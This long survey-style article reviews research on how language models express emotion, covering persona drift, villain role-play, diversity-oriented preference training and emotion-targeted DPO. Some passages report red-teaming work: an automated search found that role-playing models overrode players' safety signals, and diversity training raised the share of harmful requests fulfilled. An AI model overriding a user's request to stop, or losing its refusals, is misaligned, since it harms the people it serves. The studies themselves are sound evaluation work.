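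Some of this shortfall may come from the classifier. Its estimates correlate imperfectly with human ratings (0.592 for valence and 0.719 for arousal), and regression models tend to predict values near the average when their predictions are uncertain. The classifier would therefore rate extreme text as milder than it is. Running it on equally extreme lines by human writers would show how much of the shortfall comes from the language models.

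### Anger that fades in conversation

A requested emotion can also fade as a conversation goes on. Fazzi and colleagues paired two copies of a model for 20 rounds of conversation, asking one to express a very positive mood and the other a very negative one, both with high arousal. Between the first and last exchange, the average gap in valence fell from 2.0 points to 0.2 for Llama 3, from 2.0 to 0.4 for Llama 3.2 and from 2.2 to 0.2 for Gemma 2. Only Mistral kept most of the gap, which fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

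In one conversation, Alex is supposed to feel very negative and opens by predicting another disaster. Marie, who is supposed to be delighted, laughs and suggests enjoying the ride. In his next reply, Alex laughs too and calls the uncertainty exhilarating, and in the one after that he pumps his fist in the air. Nothing has happened to improve his situation. Few angry people cheer up this quickly, although people also catch each other's moods, and the study has no human conversations for comparison.

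In another study, *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, Bardol (2025) claims that a negative prompt can itself bring out a positive answer. Bardol put 52 questions to GPT-4, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative wording. With the negative wording, 53.8% of the answers were neutral, 34.6% positive and 11.5% negative, which Bardol calls an "emotional rebound". The neutral wording produced just as many negative answers but only 15.4% positive ones. (The abstract's figures of 58%, 28% and 14% are for all three wordings together.)

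This is weak evidence about emotion. The negative prompts expressed scepticism rather than distress. In one, the user called the claim that coffee improves concentration "dubious" and asked the model to agree. GPT-4 also rated its own answers, and it was told to judge whether each took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. An answer that coffee does help would probably count as positive however dry its tone. The paper also concludes that wording makes no difference on sensitive topics, but in its table for those topics, 67% of answers were negative after negative wording and 8% after neutral wording.

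*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes an exception to the positive default, found in tests where a user keeps rejecting a model's answers to an impossible number puzzle. Over eight turns, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model expressed strong negative emotion in more than 70% of runs, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some of the Gemma runs ended in a complete breakdown. The user's messages were neutral and did not request distress, so repeated failure brought it out. A model that expresses distress in this way may still be unable to write a controlled, angry letter.

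Persona drift, the gradual loss of an assigned character, is a broader version of the same problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four judging models rated 18 symptoms. Repeating the whole persona reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method cut drift by 87%, using a separate model to compare the latest ratings with those from the start and write a short, specific correction.

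That last figure may make the method look better than it is, because the correcting model saw the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success. The study also measured symptoms such as distractibility, not emotion. Still, the method would be easy to adapt to emotion. A monitor could detect that Alex has cheered up and add an instruction for his next reply, such as "You still think the plan will fail, and Marie's jokes annoy you."

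Where the persona appears also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that return to the default assistant identity when their persona is no longer in the system prompt, even though it remains in the conversation. But models without an assigned role can also drift away from the assistant identity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked Qwen 3 32B's internal activations and found that the model stayed close to its assistant persona when coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

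### Villains who shout

Playing a villain is a hard test of control, since a convincing one may need to show contempt, malice or false warmth for a whole scene. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of 2025 play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model deducted points for lines that did not fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists. Letting the models reason first did not help.

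Among the villains, the traits with the largest average deductions were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully of *Trainspotting*, was among the easiest villains to play. In a scene between two scheming immortals, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced their battle of wits with insults, threats and shoving. The scene would score well if emotional range were measured by counting angry sentences, but it lacks the controlled hostility it needed.

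Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. They did not test this explanation, and one of their results does not fit it well. "Loyal" had an average deduction of 3.43 among moral paragons, more than "cruel" had among villains (3.33), though no safety policy discourages loyalty. Perhaps any trait is hard to play when a character has to show it through choices over a whole scene.

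*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test by comparing OLMo 3.1 32B before and after DPO. The researchers called a scene immoral if at least two of its three characters were. Higher scores are better.

| Checkpoint | Fidelity to character, moral | Fidelity to character, immoral | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
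| After SFT | 15.9 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| After DPO | 16.7 | 7.0 | 25.4 | 17.8 |

Fidelity to immoral characters roughly halved during DPO, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. This is good evidence that preference tuning causes part of the problem, but it doesn't show that safety training specifically is responsible, because preference data also rewards helpfulness and a pleasant style. The overall gap was already 4.3 points after SFT, compared with 7.6 after DPO, and the researchers did not test the base model. Part of the gap may exist because scheming is harder to write than kindness. The loss was steepest for a character's goals and morals, while traits such as extraversion were preserved fairly well. Prompts that specify a villain's goals may therefore need more reinforcement than prompts that describe his temper.

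Telling the model more firmly to stay in character hardly worked. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the overall score for immoral scenes from 18.9 to 19.7 and lowered the score for moral ones from 24.9 to 23.3. Jun and colleagues did better by changing how the model chooses each word. They ran it with the full profile and again with a sanitized profile that left out the immoral traits, then combined the two sets of scores:

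z = z_full + α(z_full − z_sanitized)

Here z is the logarithm of a word's probability, up to a constant, and α is 1. If the full profile gives the word "trust" a probability of 4% in a con man's speech and the sanitized one gives it 1%, the formula multiplies the 4% by 4, which gives 16% before rescaling. A word with the same probability under both profiles gets no boost. Unlike a higher temperature, this directly counteracts a bias against the character. Fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. A safety classifier also flagged more of their lines, up from 0.30% to 0.69% for Qwen3-8B and from 0.22% to 0.50% for Mistral Small. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and roughly doubles the computation.

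### Grief and relief in one diary entry

Mixed emotion is harder to request than anger, because a model can mention both feelings and still resolve them. The following example is invented, and none of the studies above tested this kind of prompt. A user might ask:

> Write a diary entry by a woman whose father has just died after four years in her care. She feels both grief and relief.

An aligned model would plausibly begin with the empty chair and her tears. Next it would mention relief, but relief that his pain is over. It might end with her deciding that he would want her to rest, and that feeling relieved does not mean she loved him less. Every sentence is reasonable, and the entry does contain both words. But her relief at being free has become kindness towards him, and the grief has turned into comfort. That is a change of feeling, with little conflict at any point. A more exact request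 can close off these exits:

> Write her diary entry after the first night alone. She slept for nine hours and is glad, for her own sake, that nobody called out. She also left his baby monitor switched on. Keep both feelings in every paragraph, and don't let either explain or excuse the other. She does not forgive herself, thank him or learn anything. End while she is washing his cup.

The entry might now begin, "I slept until nine and it was wonderful. The monitor was on all night, turned up full." The silence causes both feelings, so the model cannot deal with one and then move on to the other. The words "for her own sake" keep the relief selfish. Banning forgiveness and lessons rules out the usual consoling ending, and the cup gives the model another way to end. A human-written paragraph with the same kind of ambivalence might help further, since such examples worked well for single emotions.

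Specifying the exact emotion in a prompt gives the user control over the output but doesn't make the outputs more diverse. Ten samples would all express the same ambivalence, most of which the user has already specified. A wider range of emotions requires different prompts, such as one about a daughter who is furious with the brother who never visited and another about a daughter who is ashamed that she feels nothing. To check the results, readers should mark which of the two requested feelings appear in each passage, because a single label for the whole entry would also count the consoling version as mixed.

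### Conflicts with other instructions

Asking for an emotion can interfere with the rest of the task. With the best prompts in Sahler and Jentzsch's study, about six of the 240 factual answers failed, compared with none at baseline. In these answers, the model used the failure to express the emotion rather than getting the facts wrong, for instance by expressing sadness that it did not know the chemical formula for table salt. The fine-tuned model failed on about 23, and at least one of those answers was false. Requests for step-by-step reasoning often led to one-word answers, which the model then tried to justify as emotional.

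Hostile roles create a sharper conflict, because the character should frighten the player but stop when the player has had enough. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had three models play a menacing game character, with instructions to stay in character, remain menacing and respect the player's safety signals. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B tended to stay in character but overrode the player's signals in 58% and 62% of conversations, respectively.

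The researchers ran an automated search for the user behaviour most likely to cause failures, so these rates are not typical of ordinary play. Claude lapsed mostly when players tried to pause the scene or step outside it, and a game designer may well prefer that mistake to a villain who ignores a request to stop. A role prompt should therefore specify the signal for pausing and what happens next, for example that the villain leaves the room and the narrator asks whether to continue.

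## Preference training that rewards rare answers

Users can prompt a model for an emotion it rarely expresses by default, but they have to know what to ask for. Training can change the default itself. Preference tuning is one of the stages that narrow a model's output, so several groups have modified it to give unusual answers more influence. Nearly all of them measure variety in general rather than emotional variety.

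### What ordinary DPO learns from a pair

DPO trains on a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 once the chosen answer is twice as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one is half as likely.

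The formula uses only two answers to each prompt. Developers often sample several, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. A story that scores almost as well as the top one but is very different from it never becomes a chosen answer. Over thousands of prompts, the model learns to write whatever kind of story the reward model ranks first, however small the margin.

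### Choosing the rarest good answer

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep this loss and change how the pairs are picked. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. Sample a pool of answers from the model.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Form a good group and a poor group. With a threshold ρ of 0.3, the good group contains the answers in the top 30% of the range of scores, and the poor group those in the bottom 30%.
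4. Choose the rarest answer in the good group, reject the commonest in the poor group, and train on that pair.

At ρ = 0 this is ordinary DPO, and at ρ = 0.5 every answer belongs to a group. The researchers measured rarity in three ways: low probability under the model itself, infrequent words, and assessment by another language model.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. For names, cities and jobs, the researchers divided the number of different answers by the number of valid outputs. The average was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, with both methods drawing new samples during training. The 45.6% gain reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between the last two figures in percentage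 points. DivPO's average was over six times DPO's, and 99.8% of its outputs were valid. But the training reward checked only the format, so the quality threshold had no effect.

The paper's 74.6% gain in story diversity measures how many more distinct words DivPO used than DPO when the model wrote five keywords for a story with a given title. DivPO's reward score was 6.4% lower. To get stories, the researchers gave the keywords to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each set. With ρ at about 0.1, the stories from DivPO's keywords matched those from DPO's in quality and had more varied wording. Since the model that wrote the paragraphs was not trained with DivPO, this test gives little evidence of how DivPO changes the feeling of a story.

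For general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 10,000 real user prompts and evaluated with AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rates below are corrected for length.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Different words | Win rate, in per cent | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,393 | 23.6 | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3 | 1,915 |
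| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.7 | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3 | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3 | 3,878 |

With ρ = 0.4, a model trained with DivPO uses 46.2% more different words than one trained with DPO, but only 4% more than the original model, so DivPO mostly avoids a loss that DPO would have caused. The paper also reports a 2.4% relative improvement in win rate over DPO, but this is a gain of only one percentage point, which is less than the standard error. At ρ = 0.5, the answers become much longer, which by itself increases the number of different words.

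Counting words is also a weak test of diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that a measure of word variety stayed stable or rose during post-training while diversity of meaning fell.

### Giving unusual winners more weight

DivPO discards most of the answers in its pool. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) instead keep the pairs and weight each pair's DPO loss by the chosen answer's deviation, which is its average distance from all the other answers to the same prompt in meaning, style or both. They first adjust the deviations so that the lowest is 0 and they add up to the number of answers. For example, average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 could become weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a pair would have no effect if its chosen answer was the most typical one and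 would count double if it was the most unusual.

The weight depends only on the winner. If a furious story loses to a gentle one, its own rarity does not reduce the penalty, and the penalty is larger if the gentle story is unusual.

Chung and colleagues used about 421,000 human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts, and measured quality by upvotes. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these stories, then applied the weighted method, which they call diversified DPO (DDPO). When the weight included both kinds of distance, the Llama model's stories varied about as much in meaning as the human ones and slightly less in style. A reward model based on upvotes scored the Llama model's stories only slightly below GPT-4o's, even when the prompt told GPT-4o to vary its stories.

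Five of the researchers also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They rated DDPO's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time, and said it contained the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. When they compared DDPO with ordinary DPO trained on the same data, they rated DDPO's set more diverse in 62% of comparisons and DPO's in 26%, although they hardly agreed on these ratings (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement). DDPO's lead on quality, 50% to 34%, was not statistically significant. Ordinary DPO also produced more varied stories than GPT-4o, so much of DDPO's advantage over commercial models probably comes from training on human stories rather than from the weighting.

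One prompt in the paper is a line of dialogue: "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." In three of GPT-4o's four stories, a man doubts himself and his partner reassures him. In one of the DPO stories, a king murders his wife because of a prophecy. The DDPO stories are about a president who cannot bring himself to kill, a couple with dark secrets sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a young bear who faces an arranged marriage. Their subjects are far more varied than GPT-4o's, and their mood seems darker, but the murder in the DPO story suggests that human stories can bring back dark material without any reward for rarity.

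### Both methods on the same tests

Neither group included a safety test in its main experiments. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) include one in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, which also introduces their method, ReDiPO. They sample 16 answers each from a base model and its aligned version, and have the aligned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style. After removing unsafe and low-scoring answers, they pair answers with similar reward scores and mark as preferred the one less similar to its nearest neighbour in the pool. They then use these pairs for ordinary DPO. Unlike DivPO, ReDiPO is designed to hold quality constant within each pair, so that the model learns mainly from the difference in diversity.

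The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. NoveltyBench counts how many of ten answers differ in substance, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and HarmBench measures how often it fulfils harmful requests. The last two rows come from a separate comparison on story prompts, in which DDPO used human stories as training data.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Distinct answers out of 10 | Instructions followed, in per cent | Harmful requests fulfilled, in per cent |
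|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.8 | 34.9 | 41.3 |
| Aligned model | 2.6 | 81.7 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 2.6 | 81.3 | 6.3 |
| DivPO | 2.6 | 83.2 | 5.0 |
| ReDiPO | 6.0 | 81.2 | 2.9 |
| DDPO, story prompts | 6.8 | 56.6 | 29.6 |
| ReDiPO, story prompts | 5.9 | 81.7 | 7.5 |

DivPO did not increase the number of distinct answers here, and the number fell slightly for OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This need not contradict the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, who mostly counted words. Samuel and colleagues measured rarity by the model's own probability, and an answer can be improbable because of its phrasing even if it has the same meaning as the others. Their implementation may also differ from the original in ways that matter.

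The DDPO model produced the most distinct answers of the trained models, but it followed far fewer instructions than the aligned model and fulfilled seven times as many harmful requests. The training data may have caused this, rather than the extra weight DDPO gives to rare answers, because Reddit stories are poor examples of how to follow a formatting instruction or refuse a request. The comparison did not include ordinary DPO on the same stories, so it cannot separate the two effects.

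ReDiPO performs best overall, but on Llama 3.1 8B it lowered the share of instructions followed from 74.3% to 68.4%. DivPO did worse, at 60.4%. ReDiPO also did not reduce harmful answers on the story prompts, where its rate was somewhat higher than the aligned model's. All the models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Changing other stages of training

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes variants of DPO that replace the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model, some of which preserve more diversity. None of them would restore what a model lost during SFT, such as most of the conflict in OLMo's *New Yorker* continuations, because preference tuning can only work with what remains after SFT.

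In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier, in pretraining and SFT. They put a short description in front of each pretraining document, with entries such as "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure", so the model learns to write a description before the text. The descriptions remain in the SFT examples but are excluded from the loss. SFT therefore changes how the model writes about a subject without directly teaching it which subjects to pick. At inference, the model writes its own description before it answers.

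A method that pretrains the model with annotations closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between an ordinary fine-tuned model and its base model, in a test with a 2.5-billion-parameter model on stories that begin "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story on eight attributes, including the main character's name, location, genre and imagery, but not emotion. Adding an entry such as "MOOD: resentful" to the descriptions might let the model keep the range of moods it learned in pretraining. However, the method deliberately lets supervised fine-tuning change how the model turns a description into text, so a resentful plan could still become a mild story. The need for annotations during pretraining also rules the method out for most existing models.

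A simpler approach is to fine-tune on enough human answers to the same kind of prompt. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the chance that two independent answers to a prompt coincide:

C = Σ pᵢ²

Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a ratio of 1 when the two are equally diverse. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough human responses, SFT brought all four close to 1. On programming tasks, some models began below 1, meaning their solutions were more varied than people's. Fine-tuning moved those models towards 1 as well, whereas a reward for rarity would have pushed them further below 1.

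A model can have a ratio of 1 even if its answers don't match people's. If people's letters are 60% sad and 40% angry, C is 0.52. A model whose letters are 60% joyful and 40% calm has the same C, so its ratio is 1. Fine-tuning on human letters should correct the emotions as well as their spread, because it imitates the whole distribution. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in C is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. This guarantee is weak for long texts. An average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which allows a gap of 2.2, although C can never exceed 1. The surveys and programs in the study do not show how much human fiction it would take to restore a realistic share of angry stories.

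Other methods at this stage use examples that models have written. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects answers from several models, groups them by meaning, and fine-tunes on a selection covering as many groups as possible. It also adds random noise to the internal representation of special tokens in the prompt, during both training and use, so that different noise leads to different answers. On story prompts, Qwen2.5 7B's diversity score rose from 30.2 to 41.4 and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0, compared with 30.9 and 43.7 after ordinary SFT. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) fine-tunes a model to insert markers that switch it to a freer style, closer to that of a base model. People rated its stories more creative than those of the ordinary aligned model in 70.3% of comparisons. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts from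 the base model, continues its pretraining on creative writing, restores its ability to follow instructions, and then applies reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the model can write a group of answers to each prompt, so a reward can depend on how much they differ. Samuel and colleagues describe one recent method that uses a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and another that treats the answers' embeddings as a determinantal point process. In the second method, the similarity matrix for two answers with similarity s has determinant 1 − s², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. Both methods generate and compare groups of answers throughout training, which takes more compute than DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

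*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) criticises earlier diversity bonuses because their designers had no theory of how much diversity is enough. For emotion, human writing could give at least a rough answer, but a reward based on embedding distance does not use it.

### Six stories about coming home

All these rewards depend on what counts as a difference. Suppose a model writes six stories about someone coming home, and a reward model scores each from 0 to 10.

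| Story | Quality | Topic | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | Soldier | Warmth |
| B | 8.4 | Soldier | Warmth |
| C | 8.2 | Astronaut | Warmth |
| D | 7.8 | Soldier | Anger |
| E | 5.2 | Soldier | Sadness |
| F | 4.0 | Nurse | Warmth |

Ordinary DPO would choose A and reject F. The scores span 5 points, so with ρ = 0.3, DivPO's good group starts at 7.5 and contains A, B, C and D. Its poor group ends at 5.5 and contains E and F. To keep the example simple, rarity here depends on how often a label appears among all six stories.

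If rarity is measured by topic, DivPO chooses C, the only astronaut, and rejects E, because soldiers are common. This trains the model to produce warm stories over sad ones. If rarity is measured by emotion, DivPO chooses D, the angry soldier, and rejects F, because warmth is common. With the same pool, scores and algorithm, selecting by topic narrows the emotional range and selecting by emotion widens it.

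The quality threshold can also exclude an emotion before rarity is considered. If the reward model penalized bleak endings and gave D only 7.4, D would drop out of the good group, leaving three warm stories to choose from. A small penalty like this is plausible because preference data is slightly positive. Raising ρ to 0.4 would readmit D, along with any other story that scored at least 7.0. ReDiPO's safety and quality filters and its rewriting step carry a similar risk. One of the researchers found that 70% to 93% of rewritten answers kept their topic at least partly, but did not check whether angry answers stayed angry.

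*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examines the emotional arcs and openings of stories from models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity, and finds that both still collapsed into fewer patterns. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. This would be expected if the arcs reflect a tilt, because rewarding different words or subjects doesn't remove the tilt.

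An example from Samuel and colleagues points the same way. They asked Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for a game about a child lost underground. The aligned model kept producing translucent spirits of lost children, with names like Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw. After ReDiPO, all ten monsters were different, including a watcher made of broken glass and a stone-bodied spider. The researchers say that the backstories no longer repeat the same emotional template. Yet of the three excerpted in the main text, one still concerns the "desperate silence of a lost child" and another the fading memories of a decaying library, so the melancholy tone has changed less than the monsters themselves.

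Measuring rarity by emotion would be better, but it could still reward the wrong emotion. Suppose 20% of human letters are angry and 3% are indifferent, while 5% of a model's letters are angry and 2% are indifferent. Training would favour indifference because it is rarer in the model's letters, even though anger falls much further short of the human rate. Rewarding the emotion with the largest shortfall against human writing would correct this.

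Either version would need a good classifier, because selecting stories with rare labels also selects mislabeled ones. If 20 stories in 1,000 express grief, and a classifier finds half of them but also labels 2% of the other 980 as grief, about 20 of its 30 "grief" labels are wrong, and training would reward those stories for a feeling they do not express.

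## Training on emotional targets

Rewarding rare answers widens a model's emotional range only if those answers happen to differ in emotion. A more direct approach is to name the emotion in the training objective, so that a furious letter scores higher because it is furious. This requires a source of furious letters to train on and a program that can recognise them, and researchers have had trouble with both.

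### Training towards a point

*VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026) describes an emotional target with two numbers, valence v\* and arousal a\*, each between −1 and 1. Elation might be (0.8, 0.7) and quiet gloom (−0.5, −0.4). A short tag before the prompt gives the model the two numbers.

To build the training data, Kim had Llama 3.1 8B write eight replies to each of 8,062 prompts. A regressor, meaning a model that predicts a number rather than a label, then estimated the valence v and arousal a of every reply. It had learned from EmoBank, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences with human ratings of both. The distance of a reply from its target is

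d = √((v − v\*)² + (a − a\*)²)

Kim paired replies whose distances differed by more than 0.2, marked the closer one as chosen and the other as rejected, and trained with the ordinary DPO loss.

On EmoBank's test sentences, the average distance from the target was 0.138 when the prompt only stated the two numbers, 0.122 when it also included four examples, and 0.092 after training. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. However, in a blind comparison, a language model rated the trained model's replies as less relevant (3.11 out of 5, against 3.68 with the plain prompt) and less natural (3.16 against 3.52). Kim did not test instruction-following, but a drop in relevance of that size suggests it would decline somewhat.

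### How far the replies move

The correlation between requested and achieved valence was 0.93, which looks like excellent control. Kim and Khalid returned to what appears to be the same model a month later and asked for much stronger emotions than EmoBank usually contains. They held one coordinate at 0, moved the other from −1 to 1, and measured the gain, which is the slope of the replies against the requests. For one prompt,

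gain = Σ (t − t̄)(â(t) − ā) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here t is the requested value, â(t) is the regressor's estimate for the reply, and t̄ and ā are their averages over the sweep. The published figure is the average over many prompts. The gain is 1 for a model that meets every request in full and 0 for one that ignores the request.

The trained Llama model's gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When the tag requested the most pleasant tone possible, the replies averaged only about 0.19. Yet the correlation in the same sweep was 0.94. For a single prompt, the two measures are related by

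correlation = gain × (spread of requests / spread of replies)

Replies that all shrink towards neutral keep their correlation with the requests, as in the earlier example of five requested valence levels. Here, a gain of 0.26 with a correlation of 0.94 implies that the replies covered roughly 28% of the requested range.

Kim and Khalid then changed the training data by drawing targets evenly from the whole square of possible values, instead of from EmoBank, where most sentences are close to neutral. They also sampled more candidates per prompt (16) at a higher temperature (1.2). The extreme error in the table is the average gap between requested and achieved valence for requests beyond ±0.9.

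| Training data | Valence gain | Arousal gain | Extreme error | Distance on EmoBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, EmoBank targets | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.092 |
| Llama, even targets | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.111 |
| Llama, even targets and hotter, larger pool | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B, even targets and hotter, larger pool | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.092 |

The gain in valence rose by half but is still well below 1. Arousal hardly moved in Llama, and its gain varied widely between three training runs (a standard deviation of 0.07, against 0.02 for valence). The researchers caution that the full recipe changes the targets, the temperature and the number of candidates at once. Their table separates the effect of the targets from that of the pool, and each adds about 0.07 to the valence gain, but it doesn't separate the effect of the temperature from that of the number of candidates.

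Measurement error may account for part of the shortfall, as with Fazzi and colleagues' classifier. In the examples of strongly emotional targets from EmoBank, the requested valence was only −0.56, 0.50 and 0.44. If hardly any EmoBank sentences are rated near 1, the regressor is unlikely to predict 1 even for an ecstatic sentence. A second regressor gave the same result, but it seems to have been trained on the same data and would share the problem. The arousal estimates are also less reliable than the valence estimates. Their agreement with human ratings is 0.55, compared with 0.79 for valence, where 1 is perfect agreement. That alone would tend to flatten the measured arousal.

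Nobody has asked readers how intense the replies are, or measured the gain of human replies to the same targets. If the human gain were 0.6, a model at 0.40 would have reached two thirds of it, and a gain of 1 would be the wrong standard. The improvement from 0.26 to 0.40 would still be valid, since both were measured with the same instrument.

### The limits of the candidate pool

Kim and Khalid attribute the weak response to the narrow emotional range of the candidate replies. Among the replies sampled for a prompt in the standard way, the most extreme averaged a valence of about 0.22, in either direction, and an arousal of about 0.13. When the requested valence is 1, the best candidate is therefore only mildly pleasant, and DPO treats it as the winner. No elated reply enters a pair, so training never directly raises the probability of one. DPO also pushes the model away from duller replies,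 which could have made its replies more extreme than the examples, but its average valence for the most pleasant request was 0.19, close to the pool's limit of about 0.22.

To test whether the text tag was the cause, the researchers replaced it with a learned numerical code. The valence gain was no better, at 0.21 or less. This makes the candidates a more likely cause but does not prove that they are.

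The rule for choosing pairs may worsen the results for arousal. Two replies form a pair only if their distances from the target differ by more than 0.2. When every candidate's arousal lies between about −0.13 and 0.13, few pairs differ by that much on arousal alone, so training discards most of the information about arousal. Kim and Khalid kept the threshold at 0.2, although 0.1 had worked better overall in Kim's earlier experiments.

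Another option is to repeat the process, sampling new candidates from the model after each round of training. If the first round moves the best candidate from 0.22 to 0.35, the second could start from 0.35. The study sampled only from the original model, so it doesn't show how much repeated rounds would help. Candidates sampled at a higher temperature also need a quality check, because selection is based only on emotion and could favor a garbled reply with the right emotional words.

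The difficulty of changing arousal matters because the emotions missing from OLMo's fiction, conflict and surprise, are mostly high in arousal. A method that changes valence but not arousal could make a story gloomier without adding any conflict.

### What a point leaves out

Valence and arousal scores cannot distinguish every emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B rated anger at (−0.67, 0.87) and fear at (−0.70, 0.80) on the two scales. These points are 0.08 apart, which is less than the average distance between the output of Kim's trained model and its targets, although the regressor's scale may not match Llama's. A request for unpleasant, agitated prose could therefore produce fear instead of anger. In OLMo's stories, which lacked conflict but not fear, this would increase the wrong emotion.

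Valence targets work less well for mixed emotion, because opposed feelings average out. If the target is a valence near 0, a bittersweet farewell and a bus timetable earn the same reward, so training does not favor the farewell. A better target would include a separate measure of how strongly a text expresses opposed feelings, such as the one Öhman and Mohammad derived from several points on an emotion wheel.

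Variety still depends on someone choosing different points, as it does with prompts that name an emotion. A developer could draw the points at random from the ratings of human letters on the same subject. But with a gain of 0.40, the letters would differ in valence by only 40% as much as the requested points. To get a letter with a valence of 0.2, the developer could request about 0.5, but no request would reliably make Llama write a letter with a valence above about 0.38.

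*DSPO* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the spread of emotions in the reward. The model is given a picture, lists several emotions the picture might express, and then chooses one. An emotion on the list gets a higher reward if removing it would move the list's average further from an estimate of how people see the picture. This trains a model to recognise emotion in images, not to express it in text, so it doesn't show that such a reward would produce angrier stories.

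Adding a plain reward for entropy to standard reinforcement learning raised the spread of the model's answers from 0.581 to 0.763, but moved them further from the human distribution (KL divergence rose from 0.702 to 0.884). DSPO had a smaller spread (0.696) and a much lower divergence (0.372). This supports using the human distribution as the target for writing too, although DSPO uses an average, which could hide mixed emotion.

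Training on distributions also requires checking the texts the model generates. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model told a greater variety of jokes than the original model but consistently left out the punchline. The fine-tuned model also cut off about one story in three, and its answer to a question about its feelings was less empathetic than the original's.

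### Steering as a source of missing candidates

If a model will not write an extreme reply on request, changing its internal activations may force one out. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes while it processes text. To find a direction for anger, researchers average the activations for many angry texts and subtract the average for texts with other emotions. They then add a multiple of this difference while the model writes:

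new activation = old activation + λ × direction

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) reports how 190 people rated text written under such steering. Each participant read the outputs for one of 19 prompts, with six target emotions and eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35, and rated from 0 to 7 how strongly each output expressed each emotion. The table shows the average rating for the target emotion.

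| Target emotion | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

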